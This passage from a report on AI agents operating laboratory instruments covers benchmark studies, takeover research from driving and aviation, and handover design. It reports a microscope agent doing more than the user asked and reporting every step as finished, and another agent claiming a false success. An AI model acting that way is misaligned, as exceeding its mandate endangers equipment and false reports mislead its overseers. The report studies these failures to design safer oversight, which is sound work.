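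Pairs of cooperating agents more often exceeded the limits on time or calls. Johnson and Abshire compare this with earlier reports of agents that keep acting after they have effectively finished. Single agents more often failed because they reached the result without using the tool that the test expected. Both count as failures, although exceeding a limit is a failure to stop and skipping the expected tool may be harmless. The overall pass rate therefore doesn't measure how often an agent did something dangerous.

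The study also tested whether past scores could help a laboratory choose a configuration for new work. A statistical model used the configuration and the task to predict whether a run would pass. For new configurations on familiar tasks, it ranked a passing run above a failing one about 78% of the time. For unfamiliar tasks, the figure fell to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents may still pass new tasks, but a laboratory can't assume that the configuration that scored best on old tasks will be the best, or the safest, on a new one.

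A simulator also contains only the faults that someone programmed into it. On a real microscope, the agents positioned samples fairly reliably because fixed, calibrated software did the calculations. They were least reliable at counting defects in a scanned part, because they wrote new analysis code each time.

### The atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it on a flexible arm, the cantilever. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA, an agent system built to run such a microscope, and AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for testing it on the real instrument.

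Some tasks take a single step, such as withdrawing the tip or setting the image width to 200 nanometres. Others take several, such as taking an image with given settings, opening the file and calculating the highest point. In AILA, a planner passes each task to one of two agents. One controls the microscope by writing and running Python code based on the manual, and the other analyses the images.

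The team tried every task three times with each of four models, all released before 2025, and counted a task as successful only if all three attempts succeeded. GPT-4o completed 65% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo 32.8%. GPT-4o completed 88.3% of the tasks that needed only the manual, but 23.3% of those that also needed image analysis.

The breakdown of errors is more useful here, because it separates incompetence from disobedience. Across its 300 attempts, GPT-4o failed 29% of the time:

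- faulty code: 21.7%
- departing from the instructions: 5.7%
- choosing the wrong agent: 1.3%
- choosing the wrong tool: 0.3%

The 5.7% corresponds to about 17 attempts. This category includes attempts in which the code worked but did more than the user had requested, so an attempt could produce a correct image and still fail. This is a good way to score whether an agent stays within its authority, since many tests would have counted such an attempt as a success.

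The study's preprint, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), includes the log of one of these errors. A user asked the agent to change the cantilever selected in the software to a model called Dyn190Al. The agent then did the following:

1. It found the code for changing the cantilever setting and ran it, which completed the task.
2. It looked up how to bring the tip down to the sample, and did that.
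3. It looked up how to scan, and started a scan.
4. It reported all three actions as finished.

The setting only tells the software which cantilever is mounted. If nobody had fitted the new one yet, the tip would have approached the sample with the wrong settings. Every command ran without an error, so the software gave no warning.

Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agent may act from memory instead of following its instructions. The microscope agent's standing instructions for capturing an image were to set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", and scan. Another possible explanation is that the agent treated the change of cantilever as the first of these steps. If so, it ignored the condition, since nobody had directed it to approach. The log doesn't show which explanation is right.

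The team saw similar behaviour in at least one other model. The 5.7% rate is for a model from 2024 and counts all 17 or so cases of disobedience. The team doesn't report how many of them could have damaged something.

### Hidden faults and 2026 models

None of the scores so far comes from a 2026 model. The scanning tunnelling microscope study by Cheng and colleagues used two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a real instrument with real faults, but its few detailed cases are not enough to estimate an error rate.

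The agent's task was to recondition a damaged metal tip until the microscope could resolve the pattern of atoms on a crystal. This involves pressing the tip gently into the surface or applying voltage pulses, either of which can sharpen the tip or ruin it. A human expert first trained the agent and later checked its results independently. In two runs, one with each model, the agent received no human messages after the initial prompt. It succeeded both times, in 71 and 116 minutes.

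The faults tested whether the agent could tell that its assumptions no longer held. At first, nobody told the agent about the jammed motor described in the previous section. The agent noticed that the images looked wrong, but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, so it commanded longer moves. It should have stopped, because the motor could have suddenly come free and carried the tip much too far. The agent stated only later that the number of steps it had commanded didn't show how far the tip had moved.

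Telling the agent about the jam helped, but only with a strong model. Claude Opus 5 made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps, checked the result after each, and finished the task. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model given the same prompt, started with moves of 200 and 500 steps, then repeatedly commanded moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps and never finished.

In the bent-tip test, the agent first claimed to see the atomic pattern, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent then tried every procedure it had before stopping. Stopping was reasonable, since the operator took over and couldn't fix the tip either. But without the operator, the run would have ended with the agent's first claim, a false success.

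Another run shows nearly the opposite error. After 222 minutes with a new, straight tip, the agent had found no clean area of the crystal, so it stopped and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the agent could not do, and this exposed a fresh area. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild reshaping, so the tip had probably been nearly ready. The agent was right to ask for help, but its recommendation was probably wrong, and following it could have meant discarding a usable tip.

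### When an agent should ask

AFMBench can't show whether its agents ask people for help at the right time. AILA has a "NEED HELP" message, but the message passes the task to another software agent. Mandal and colleagues considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because waiting for people would slow the system down.

Le Houx proposes returning control to a person when incoming data fall outside the model's confidence bounds. This untested rule works only if low confidence predicts failure. The scores from AFMBench and the X-ray microscope can't show whether it does, because they don't include the agents' confidence. The false success with the bent tip is a warning, but one case can't show how often confident agents are wrong.

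The required accuracy depends on the costs. If a failed run costs $L$, a call for help costs $c$, and the person who answers can prevent the failure, the agent should call when its probability of failure $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a failure would waste a ten-hour run and a call takes five minutes of a scientist's time. The agent should then call if the chance of failure is above 5/600, or about 0.8%, so an agent that is 99% sure of success should still call. At night, the scientist may value an undisturbed hour of sleep as much as an hour of instrument time. This raises the threshold to 10%, so the same agent should not call.

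To use the daytime threshold, a laboratory would have to know that the runs an agent rates 99% certain succeed about 99% of the time. As with incident rates, confirming this takes about 300 runs without a failure, and few laboratories have that many comparable runs with one model before the next replaces it. A large gap between confidence and results takes fewer runs to detect. If the agent fails 10 of the first 50 runs it rated 99% certain, the laboratory should stop using the agent's confidence to decide when to call a person.

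This calculation suits wasted time and spoiled samples. Limits that protect people from injury need a different treatment, because nobody should risk an injury to avoid waking a scientist.

### Whether limits must sit outside the model

*Safe-SDL* argues that laboratories must enforce safety limits outside the model, because language models learn patterns in text without a grounded understanding of physical processes. It cites LabSafety Bench as evidence that external safeguards are "essential rather than optional".

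LabSafety Bench is weak evidence for that conclusion, because wrong answers from older models don't show how often an agent sends a dangerous command. AFMBench supports the argument better. If an agent departs from its instructions in 5.7% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one departure in a campaign of 40 runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{40} \approx 90\%$$

Most of these departures may be harmless, but a laboratory can't know in advance which ones will be.

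The opposing view is that stronger models reduce the need for external limits. A model with a departure rate ten times lower would bring the 90% down to about 20%, and one with a rate a hundred times lower would bring it down to about 2%. Results from the tunnelling microscope give this view some support. Claude Opus 5 adapted to the jam, but the smaller model didn't. In the first unaided run, the agent also took two precautions that nobody had written down as limits: it withdrew the tip when it saw a bump rising towards the tip, and it reshaped the tip more gently than its teacher had shown it.

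External limits also have drawbacks. A common remedy for a jammed motor is to raise the drive voltage slightly. The microscope's software could do this, but Cheng and colleagues had disabled that control for the agent as a safety measure, so the agent had to wait for the operator, who later raised the voltage from 170 to 180 volts. External limits depend on people to set them correctly and update them when conditions change. A filter set to 90 °C will still allow 90 °C after someone switches the solvent to tetrahydrofuran, which boils at 66 °C.

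Even with better models, there is still a case for external limits on anything that could injure someone or wreck an instrument. If an agent's departure rate were a hundredth of GPT-4o's, there would still be about a 43% chance of at least one departure in 1,000 experiments. The 2026 agent also failed to identify a jammed motor. A test small enough for a laboratory to run can't rule out rare errors. Where software or hardware can check these limits, the check usually costs little compared with the damage it prevents.

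Stronger models matter more for decisions that a fixed check can't make, such as recognising that a limit is wrong. A good record on such decisions could justify fewer routine approvals or longer runs between human reviews, but it wouldn't justify removing the over-temperature cut-out.

The limit also has to be outside the model. AILA's designers withheld the manual pages for sensitive operations such as laser alignment, and its prompts told the agent not to write new control code. They also confirmed that the agent failed to install outside software when a user asked it to. But withholding a manual page doesn't disable the command it describes, and the AFMBench tests showed that agents can't be relied on to obey instructions in a prompt. The software in the tunnelling microscope study provides stronger protection because it blocks any command the operator hasn't enabled from reaching the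 instrument.

Johnson and Abshire similarly argue for giving agents a fixed set of tools with built-in limits and refusals. However, one of their tools runs custom Python code, so a laboratory that copies the design should make sure this code can't bypass the other tools and send commands to the instrument.

### From answers to actions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed other models on earlier questions about materials science, but on AFMBench it did clearly worse than GPT-4o, and 51.7% of its attempts failed. Its most common error, which more knowledge of materials wouldn't have fixed, was giving a task to the wrong agent, for instance asking the agent that controls the microscope to analyse a saved image.

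Question sets also make the safety problem easier than it is in a laboratory. A question about hazards indicates that there are hazards to find, whereas an agent in the middle of a long run has to check for them without being prompted. A written scenario includes the relevant facts, but an agent running an instrument may not have them. The tunnelling microscope's command log, for example, didn't show that the motor had jammed. A model answering a question also doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its answer, while each action on an instrument changes the conditions for the next one, sometimes unpredictably.

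A laboratory could narrow this gap by staging written scenarios on its own equipment with harmless materials. For the toluene vessel, it could fill the flask with water, label it as toluene, and change the label to tetrahydrofuran halfway through the run while leaving the agent's limit at 90 °C. The testers would first ask the agent separately which hazards the change creates, then record whether it stops heating, how long it takes to stop, and whom it calls. They should mix in harmless changes, such as a new batch number for the same solvent, so that an agent that stops every time also fails.

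## Experiments and accident investigations on people taking over from automation

When an agent stops and calls for help, the person who answers has to handle a problem the agent could not. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of this difficulty, University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore get the rare, hard cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

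The paper draws on earlier studies of process operators and pilots, some of which compared novices with experienced operators, and reports no new experiment. When moving a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target.

Manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching the automation may control the process like a novice. She may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from her own last adjustment. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than she would during normal operation.

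Knowledge of the process also fades. Bainbridge notes a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. A laboratory could reach the same point within a few years. A chemist who ran 50 reactions before the laboratory installed the agent knows how the stirrer sounds when the mixture thickens, but a student who joined afterwards may have seen only plots of the data.

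Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge observes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This habit is not a measured minimum, but it suggests how long an operator may need to understand a chemical process well enough to make good decisions. An operator who must act sooner has to rely on minimal information.

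Operators can't realistically watch a system all the time. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, although having too many creates its own problem.

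A good controller can also hide a fault. Suppose a cooling line on the toluene vessel slowly clogs. The controller opens the coolant valve further each day, and the contents stay at 80 °C. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to rise, and the operator takes over a vessel with no spare cooling capacity.

Bainbridge recommends matching the response to the speed of the failure. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should do it automatically. A person can shut the process down if it can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

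Thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields that depend on technology to look for places where the ironies persisted.

### How researchers stage a takeover

Driving simulators have produced most of the measurements of takeover time. A typical experiment works like this:

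1. The participant sits in a simulated car and turns on the automation.
2. She reads, plays a game or watches the road, depending on the experiment.
3. The car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on a screen, or a hazard appears.
4. The software records the time until she steers, brakes or presses a button.

The time budget in these studies is the time from the takeover request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its automation. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, participants could read a text on a side screen until a visual alert and a voice prompt told them to take over. They then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on it. Any of these counted as regaining control, so a driver could meet the requirement before looking at the traffic.

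*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, another 2025 study, comes closer to an overnight laboratory run because it allowed some drivers to sleep. The seat reclined to 45 degrees during automated driving. For a takeover, it returned upright and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. After 30 seconds, the car came to a standstill. The researchers thus gave sleeping drivers a longer warning and didn't rely on them waking up.

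### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The range is wide partly because the tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which people had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, which took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment with the longest mean, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds.

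The team compared pairs of conditions within the same study to separate the causes. A positive number in the table means drivers took longer.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
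| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers who are given more time to take over from automation take longer to do it. They may use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time depends on how urgent the situation seemed as well as how fast the driver could react. Similarly, a scientist who takes ten minutes to answer a message about a low solvent bottle might respond faster in an emergency. Her quick response to a drill also doesn't show how she would react to an urgent message that looks routine.

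The practice effect matters because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Their averages therefore include many drivers who had already taken over at least once that day. A laboratory operator may go months between handovers, so the drivers' slower first attempts are a better guide to how long the operator would take.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested non-urgent takeovers by asking 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system, then resume control when prompted. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

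The researchers warned designers against using an average. They also argued that a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in routine handovers with no hazard.

In the 60-second countdown experiment, the mean response time was 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, as response times often do, about one driver in 20 would need more than 37 seconds and one in 100 more than 50. A limit of 20 seconds would be too short for a large share of drivers.

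The published means also leave out the worst cases. If 19 drivers each take over in three seconds and the twentieth never responds, the mean takeover time is three seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say their analysis can't support a general rule about how much time is safe. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

### Touching the controls and regaining control

A driver can grab the wheel without understanding why the car asked her to. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two interpretations of when manual driving starts. Some researchers count manual driving as starting when the driver's hands return to the wheel or she presses a button. Others count it from her first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the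 brake past 10% of its travel.

Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition. They cite studies in which the time to get hands and feet into position hardly changed between scenarios, possibly because the movement is largely reflex. But a startled driver who stamps on the brake also passes the 10% threshold used in their preferred measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that a very short takeover time may be a sign of danger, since people respond fastest, and sometimes most roughly, when a crash is close.

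*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 study, describes a stabilisation phase after the driver takes over, in which they have to resolve the situation that triggered the takeover request and settle back into manual driving. It cites an experiment in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites two teams who found that drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in some situations, and who therefore recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver to take over.

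Liang and colleagues estimate how much extra time this phase needs. They took examples of time budgets recommended in earlier papers, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, and subtracted the takeover times measured in the same papers. Takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, which left an average of 6.00 seconds. By these figures, drivers need more than twice as long after their first action as before it. The estimate is rough because the papers used different criteria for a good takeover, and one recommended 10 seconds partly for efficiency.

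Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as drivers get more time to take over and then get worse, partly because a driver who sees no problem may treat an early request as a false alarm. Laboratory staff could respond the same way to a call at 2 a.m. about a limit that the vessel might reach at 6 a.m.

Real cars don't necessarily give drivers the time that the experiments assume. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, from 2025, tested two vehicles in situations beyond their capabilities. When the cars drifted out of their lanes, they asked the driver to take over about half a second before crossing the line (0.56 seconds for one vehicle and 0.47 for the other). The cars had detected the problem so late that hardly any driver who waited for the request could have responded in time.

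### One person and several machines

Each driver in these experiments has one car, but a laboratory operator may be responsible for many instruments. Roboticists use a simple estimate of how many machines one person can look after:

$$N = \frac{t_{\text{alone}}}{t_{\text{attention}}} + 1$$

Here $t_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a machine runs before it needs help, and $t_{\text{attention}}$ is how long the help takes. If a vessel runs for 10 hours between calls and each call takes 30 minutes, the formula gives 21 vessels.

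With 21 vessels, the operator would never have a free minute, and each call would have to arrive just as the previous one ended, but real calls overlap. With ten such vessels and independent faults, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that when one vessel needs attention, another does too.

Shared faults are worse. If the building's cooling water fails, all ten vessels trigger calls at once, and an operator who needs 15 minutes to understand each one would reach the last after two and a quarter hours. A laboratory that staffs for the average number of calls can therefore be badly short of people when a shared fault occurs.

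Bainbridge describes several experiments on people who shared work with a computer, with mixed results. In cockpit simulations by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall performance when the workload was high. In another study by Ephrath, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

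Chu and Rouse tried adjusting the computer's help to the person's workload. The computer began making decisions when the person had one other task waiting, or three if an autopilot was steering. In a related paper, Enstrom and Rouse add that the person must know which tasks the computer has taken on. Otherwise, the operator and the software can each leave the same alarm to the other.

Sinaiko observed that people were willing to leave decisions to a computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If laboratory staff behave the same way, they will intervene most often when they have the least time to find out what the agent is doing.

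### Air France 447

Accident investigations reconstruct what trained people did in a real emergency, in much more detail than an experiment can. But investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so an investigation can't show how often people cope with the same fault.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, traces the accident to ice crystals that blocked the tubes the aircraft used to measure its airspeed. The airspeed readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected.

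The captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes earlier, after a second co-pilot took his place. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot on the right says he has the controls and raises the nose; the displayed speed soon drops from about 275 to 60 knots |
| 11 s | The co-pilot on the left says they have lost the speeds |
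| 31 s | The left-hand display shows a valid speed again |
| 45 s | The co-pilot on the left starts calling the captain |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the co-pilot on the right keeps raising the nose |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The pilot announced that he had control almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and he was already moving the stick. In a driving experiment, this would have counted as an excellent takeover, but his inputs made the aircraft climb and lose speed until it stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose.

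The crew recognised within 11 seconds that the speed readings had failed, and the co-pilot on the left noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. Both co-pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but according to the BEA, the crew never connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it.

Their flying hours are a poor measure of their manual skill. The co-pilot on the right had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but with only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. The autopilot does most of the flying on long flights, so hundreds of hours can include very little manual practice. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the totals can't prove that a decline in manual skill caused his inputs.

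The stall warning became misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, so he could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. A laboratory monitor that discards readings above its probe's range could mislead an operator in the same way, because the alarm would stop when the vessel was hottest and restart as it cooled.

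The captain had the most experience, with nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he was like an operator who arrives after the alarm. When he came in, the stall warning was stopping and the speed readings were disappearing. He had 2 minutes 46 seconds left to work out what was happening, and he hadn't seen the climb that explained it.

The pilots also failed to keep track of who was flying. Just before the captain returned, the co-pilot on the left took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without announcing it. BEA also recorded that both pilots later moved their sticks at the same time. The same confusion over who is in control could arise in a laboratory where an agent, a scientist at the front panel and a colleague with remote access can all send commands.

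### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

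The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was over 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its brakes were designed to handle. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported from the investigators' preliminary findings that the system made this determination about 1.3 seconds before impact.

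Uber's design didn't allow the system to brake hard just to soften a crash, and relied on the operator instead. She was looking towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was roughly 35 centimetres away.

She started steering about a second after she looked up, which is faster than the average driver in the simulator studies. The difference between 5.6 seconds and one second came from where she was looking, not from how quickly she reacted. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

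The half-hour limit on vigilance doesn't explain this crash either, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes. The NTSB found that the operator had been visually distracted throughout the trip. It describes such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. She was on her second lap of an established test route and had little reason to expect anything new.

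The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also held Uber responsible for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had kept the car's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking off while its own system was driving, and had not fully replaced them. It made both available again after the crash.

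In a laboratory, that would be like disconnecting a reactor's over-temperature cut-out because it interferes with the agent, and asking a scientist to watch the temperature instead, which is a much weaker safeguard.

### What carries over to a laboratory

None of these experiments tested laboratory operators, and neither accident involved an AI agent running an instrument. The findings that transfer best are about the direction of an effect rather than its exact size. People respond more slowly when they are busy with something else, and their first attempts are slower than later ones. The slowest people take far longer than the average, and a quick first action may be the wrong one. There is no obvious reason why laboratory operators would differ in these respects.

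The takeover times measured in the driving studies, which are in seconds, don't apply to laboratories. Most of a laboratory handover consists of noticing the call, travelling, and working out what state the equipment is in, and the driving studies measured only noticing well. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes is more relevant to working out the equipment's state, but it comes from the habits of people who worked at the plant every day.

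Slow processes may not give people enough time either. The operator at T2 Laboratories had about ten minutes between reporting the cooling problem and the explosion. That is over 200 times the average takeover time in the simulator studies, but less than the 15 minutes an operator might spend getting a feel for a process that is running normally.

Handover is harder in a laboratory than in a car because the scientist may be away. The driving data don't help estimate how often a scientist at home will fail to answer a call. But many experiments can stop safely without anyone's help, which an aircraft in flight can't do. If a call about one of these experiments goes unanswered, the only loss may be a sample.

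The effect of expertise is harder to judge. Most adult drivers have spent years driving by hand, so those in the simulator studies were returning to a familiar skill. A laboratory operator may know far more about the chemical reaction than a driver knows about cars, but may never have run the instrument manually or followed the steps the agent chose. The pilots of Air France 447 had thousands of flying hours between them but did not recognise a rare combination of failures in time.

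A laboratory can measure its own handovers with unannounced drills on harmless materials. It should time how long the operator takes to acknowledge the call, arrive, correctly describe the state of the equipment, and take the first correct action. It should count drills that nobody answers as failures. Even after 20 successes in 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be 14%, which is too high to rely on the person on call for a hazard that develops quickly.

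## Designing the transfer of control to a person

The person who answers an agent's call may be asleep, in another building or new to the instrument. The handover therefore has to keep the equipment safe while she catches up. Suppose the toluene vessel from the earlier sections loses its cooling at 2:13 a.m., with the contents at 85 °C and the feed pump running. A complete handover passes through eight states:

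1. Detect. The monitor registers that the coolant has stopped flowing. If it misses this, none of the later steps starts.
2. Hold new commands. The software refuses further commands from the agent and clears its queue. Otherwise, a queued command to add 20 millilitres of feed can run minutes after the alarm.
3. Bring the process to a safe state. A short fixed program closes the feed valve, switches off the heater and keeps the stirrer running. Without it, the vessel goes on warming while the phone rings.
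4. Notify. The monitor calls the operator. If the agent's own software places the call, one crash can stop both the agent and the alarm.
5. Transfer the state record. The operator receives a summary of what the equipment is doing and what the agent did. Without one, she may repeat something that has already failed.
6. Obtain acceptance. She confirms that she is taking over. If the software skips this, it can record a handover to someone who is asleep, or two colleagues can each assume that the other has responded.
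7. Let the person act. Only her commands reach the vessel, so the agent can't undo her work.
8. Return control after a check. If the agent resumes without one, it may act on an out-of-date picture of the equipment.

The fixed program should act without waiting for the operator, and the call to her can go out while the feed valve is still closing. The program controls the vessel until she accepts control, so the vessel is never without a controller. This is the same role that the simple safe controller has in a Simplex design.

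### One controller at a time

Commands from two controllers can conflict even when each command is sensible on its own. For example, an operator stops the feed pump so that the vessel can cool, but the agent finds an unfinished addition in its plan and restarts the pump. The operator sees the temperature climb again and wrongly concludes that stopping the feed didn't help.

A command that the agent sent before a handover may reach the instrument after the operator has taken control. The standard remedy in software engineering is for the driver to keep a number that goes up each time control changes hands, and to reject any command that doesn't carry the current number. If the agent held number 41 and the operator now holds 42, the driver rejects a delayed command marked 41. Commands entered at the front panel bypass the driver, so the instrument also needs a switch that selects either the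 panel or the network. The interlocks and the emergency stop must work for anyone in the room, regardless of who has control.

The LC-MS software that Liu and colleagues used refused two requests because of conflicting reservations, so such conflicts do occur on real instruments. But the software was separating one software session from another, which is easier than separating an agent from a person who is operating a valve by hand.

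Operators should have to accept control deliberately. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), drivers of semi-autonomous cars described taking control by accident when they flinched and grabbed the wheel or barely tapped the brake. In a laboratory, opening an alert or touching a screen shouldn't transfer control either. The software could ask the operator to enter the vessel's number and current temperature. This would show that she is looking at the right vessel, but not that she understands the fault. The Air France co-pilot announced almost immediately that he had control, and his first inputs made things worse.

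The software must also handle the case where nobody answers. It might call a second person after two minutes and the building's security desk after five. If each person on call answers 80% of the time, two independent calls leave a 4% chance of no answer, but a phone network failure would stop both calls. The fixed program therefore keeps control until a person takes over, and a timeout must never return control to the agent.

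A safe state can also be limited in how long it lasts. If the stirrer's backup battery lasts three hours, the laboratory has to decide beforehand what the equipment will do if nobody responds in that time. Injecting a chemical that stops the reaction would ruin the batch, but it may be the right last step. A chemist should choose the last step during the hazard analysis, when there is time to test it.

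### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

| Stop category | Power to the actuators | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | A robot arm's motors lose power at once |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped under control, then off | A centrifuge brakes to a standstill, then loses power |
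| 2 | Still on after a controlled stop | A syringe pump halts but holds its plunger against the pressure |

The choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric's summary of the emergency-stop standard. Control Design, a trade magazine for machine builders, gives the example of a mill that holds metal sheet under high tension. A category 1 stop lowers the tension gradually, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately and could break the sheet. The magazine recommends category 0 for a fire. Category 2 isn't an emergency stop, because the machine still has power and could move again.

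A pause keeps the information and positions needed to continue a run, but an emergency stop may not. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, part of the manual for a robot that moves sample plates, tells users not to pause a run with the emergency button because they may be unable to resume it. The button disables the motors, but momentum can carry the arm on until it reaches the end of its travel or hits something.

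To recover, the user removes any dropped plates, checks that the gripper is straight, releases the button and then chooses whether to retry the command, ignore it or abort the run. After a collision, the user also has to return the robot to its reference position and verify the stored positions it moves between. An agent shouldn't choose between retrying, ignoring and aborting based on its command log. If the robot had already delivered half of the reagent, retrying the command would deliver too much and ignoring it would leave too little.

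A stop signal's route also affects how quickly the equipment detects it. Standard Bots' *Safety*, a robot-arm manual, gives a worst-case detection time of 50 milliseconds for a wired emergency stop and 1,000 milliseconds for one pressed in a browser or on a tablet, depending on the network. At its default speed limit of 0.75 metres a second, the arm can travel almost 4 centimetres before the wired stop registers and 75 centimetres before the browser stop does. A remote operator's stop button is therefore a useful extra, but it can't protect a colleague standing next to the arm.

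### When stopping is the hazard

The stop categories describe motion and power. They don't indicate whether the chemicals or samples are safe once everything has stopped.

The toluene vessel needs stirring and cooling even after the feed stops, because unreacted feed keeps giving off heat as it reacts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre warns that this heat can set off a second reaction, which decomposes the mixture and releases more heat.

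Restarting a stopped stirrer can also be dangerous, because it mixes in any accumulated feed all at once. An operator who finds the stirrer stopped may want to switch it back on, so the procedure has to state when she may do so.

Some hazards appear long after equipment stops, so a powder drier may be dangerous even when its log shows that it is off. According to the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the insulation around a drier can hold heat long after it shuts down, and the powder left inside may start to decompose.

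A slice of living tissue under a microscope needs a steady flow of warm, oxygenated fluid, so stopping the pump can ruin the sample within minutes even though nothing in the room is dangerous. In cryogenic equipment, liquid helium expands to roughly 750 times its volume as it boils and warms to room temperature. If a stop closes the vent of a helium-cooled magnet, enough pressure can build up to burst the helium container. If the vent opens into a small room instead of an exhaust pipe, the gas can displace the air that people need to breathe.

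A single stop button can't suit all of these cases. Agilent recommends a main button that stops its robot and every other device on the same safety circuit at once. This is sensible for moving machinery, but the laboratory shouldn't put the vessel's stirrer and coolant pump on that circuit just because they stand on the same bench. Somebody has to decide whether each device stops, keeps running or finishes its current movement.

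### Working out the time budget

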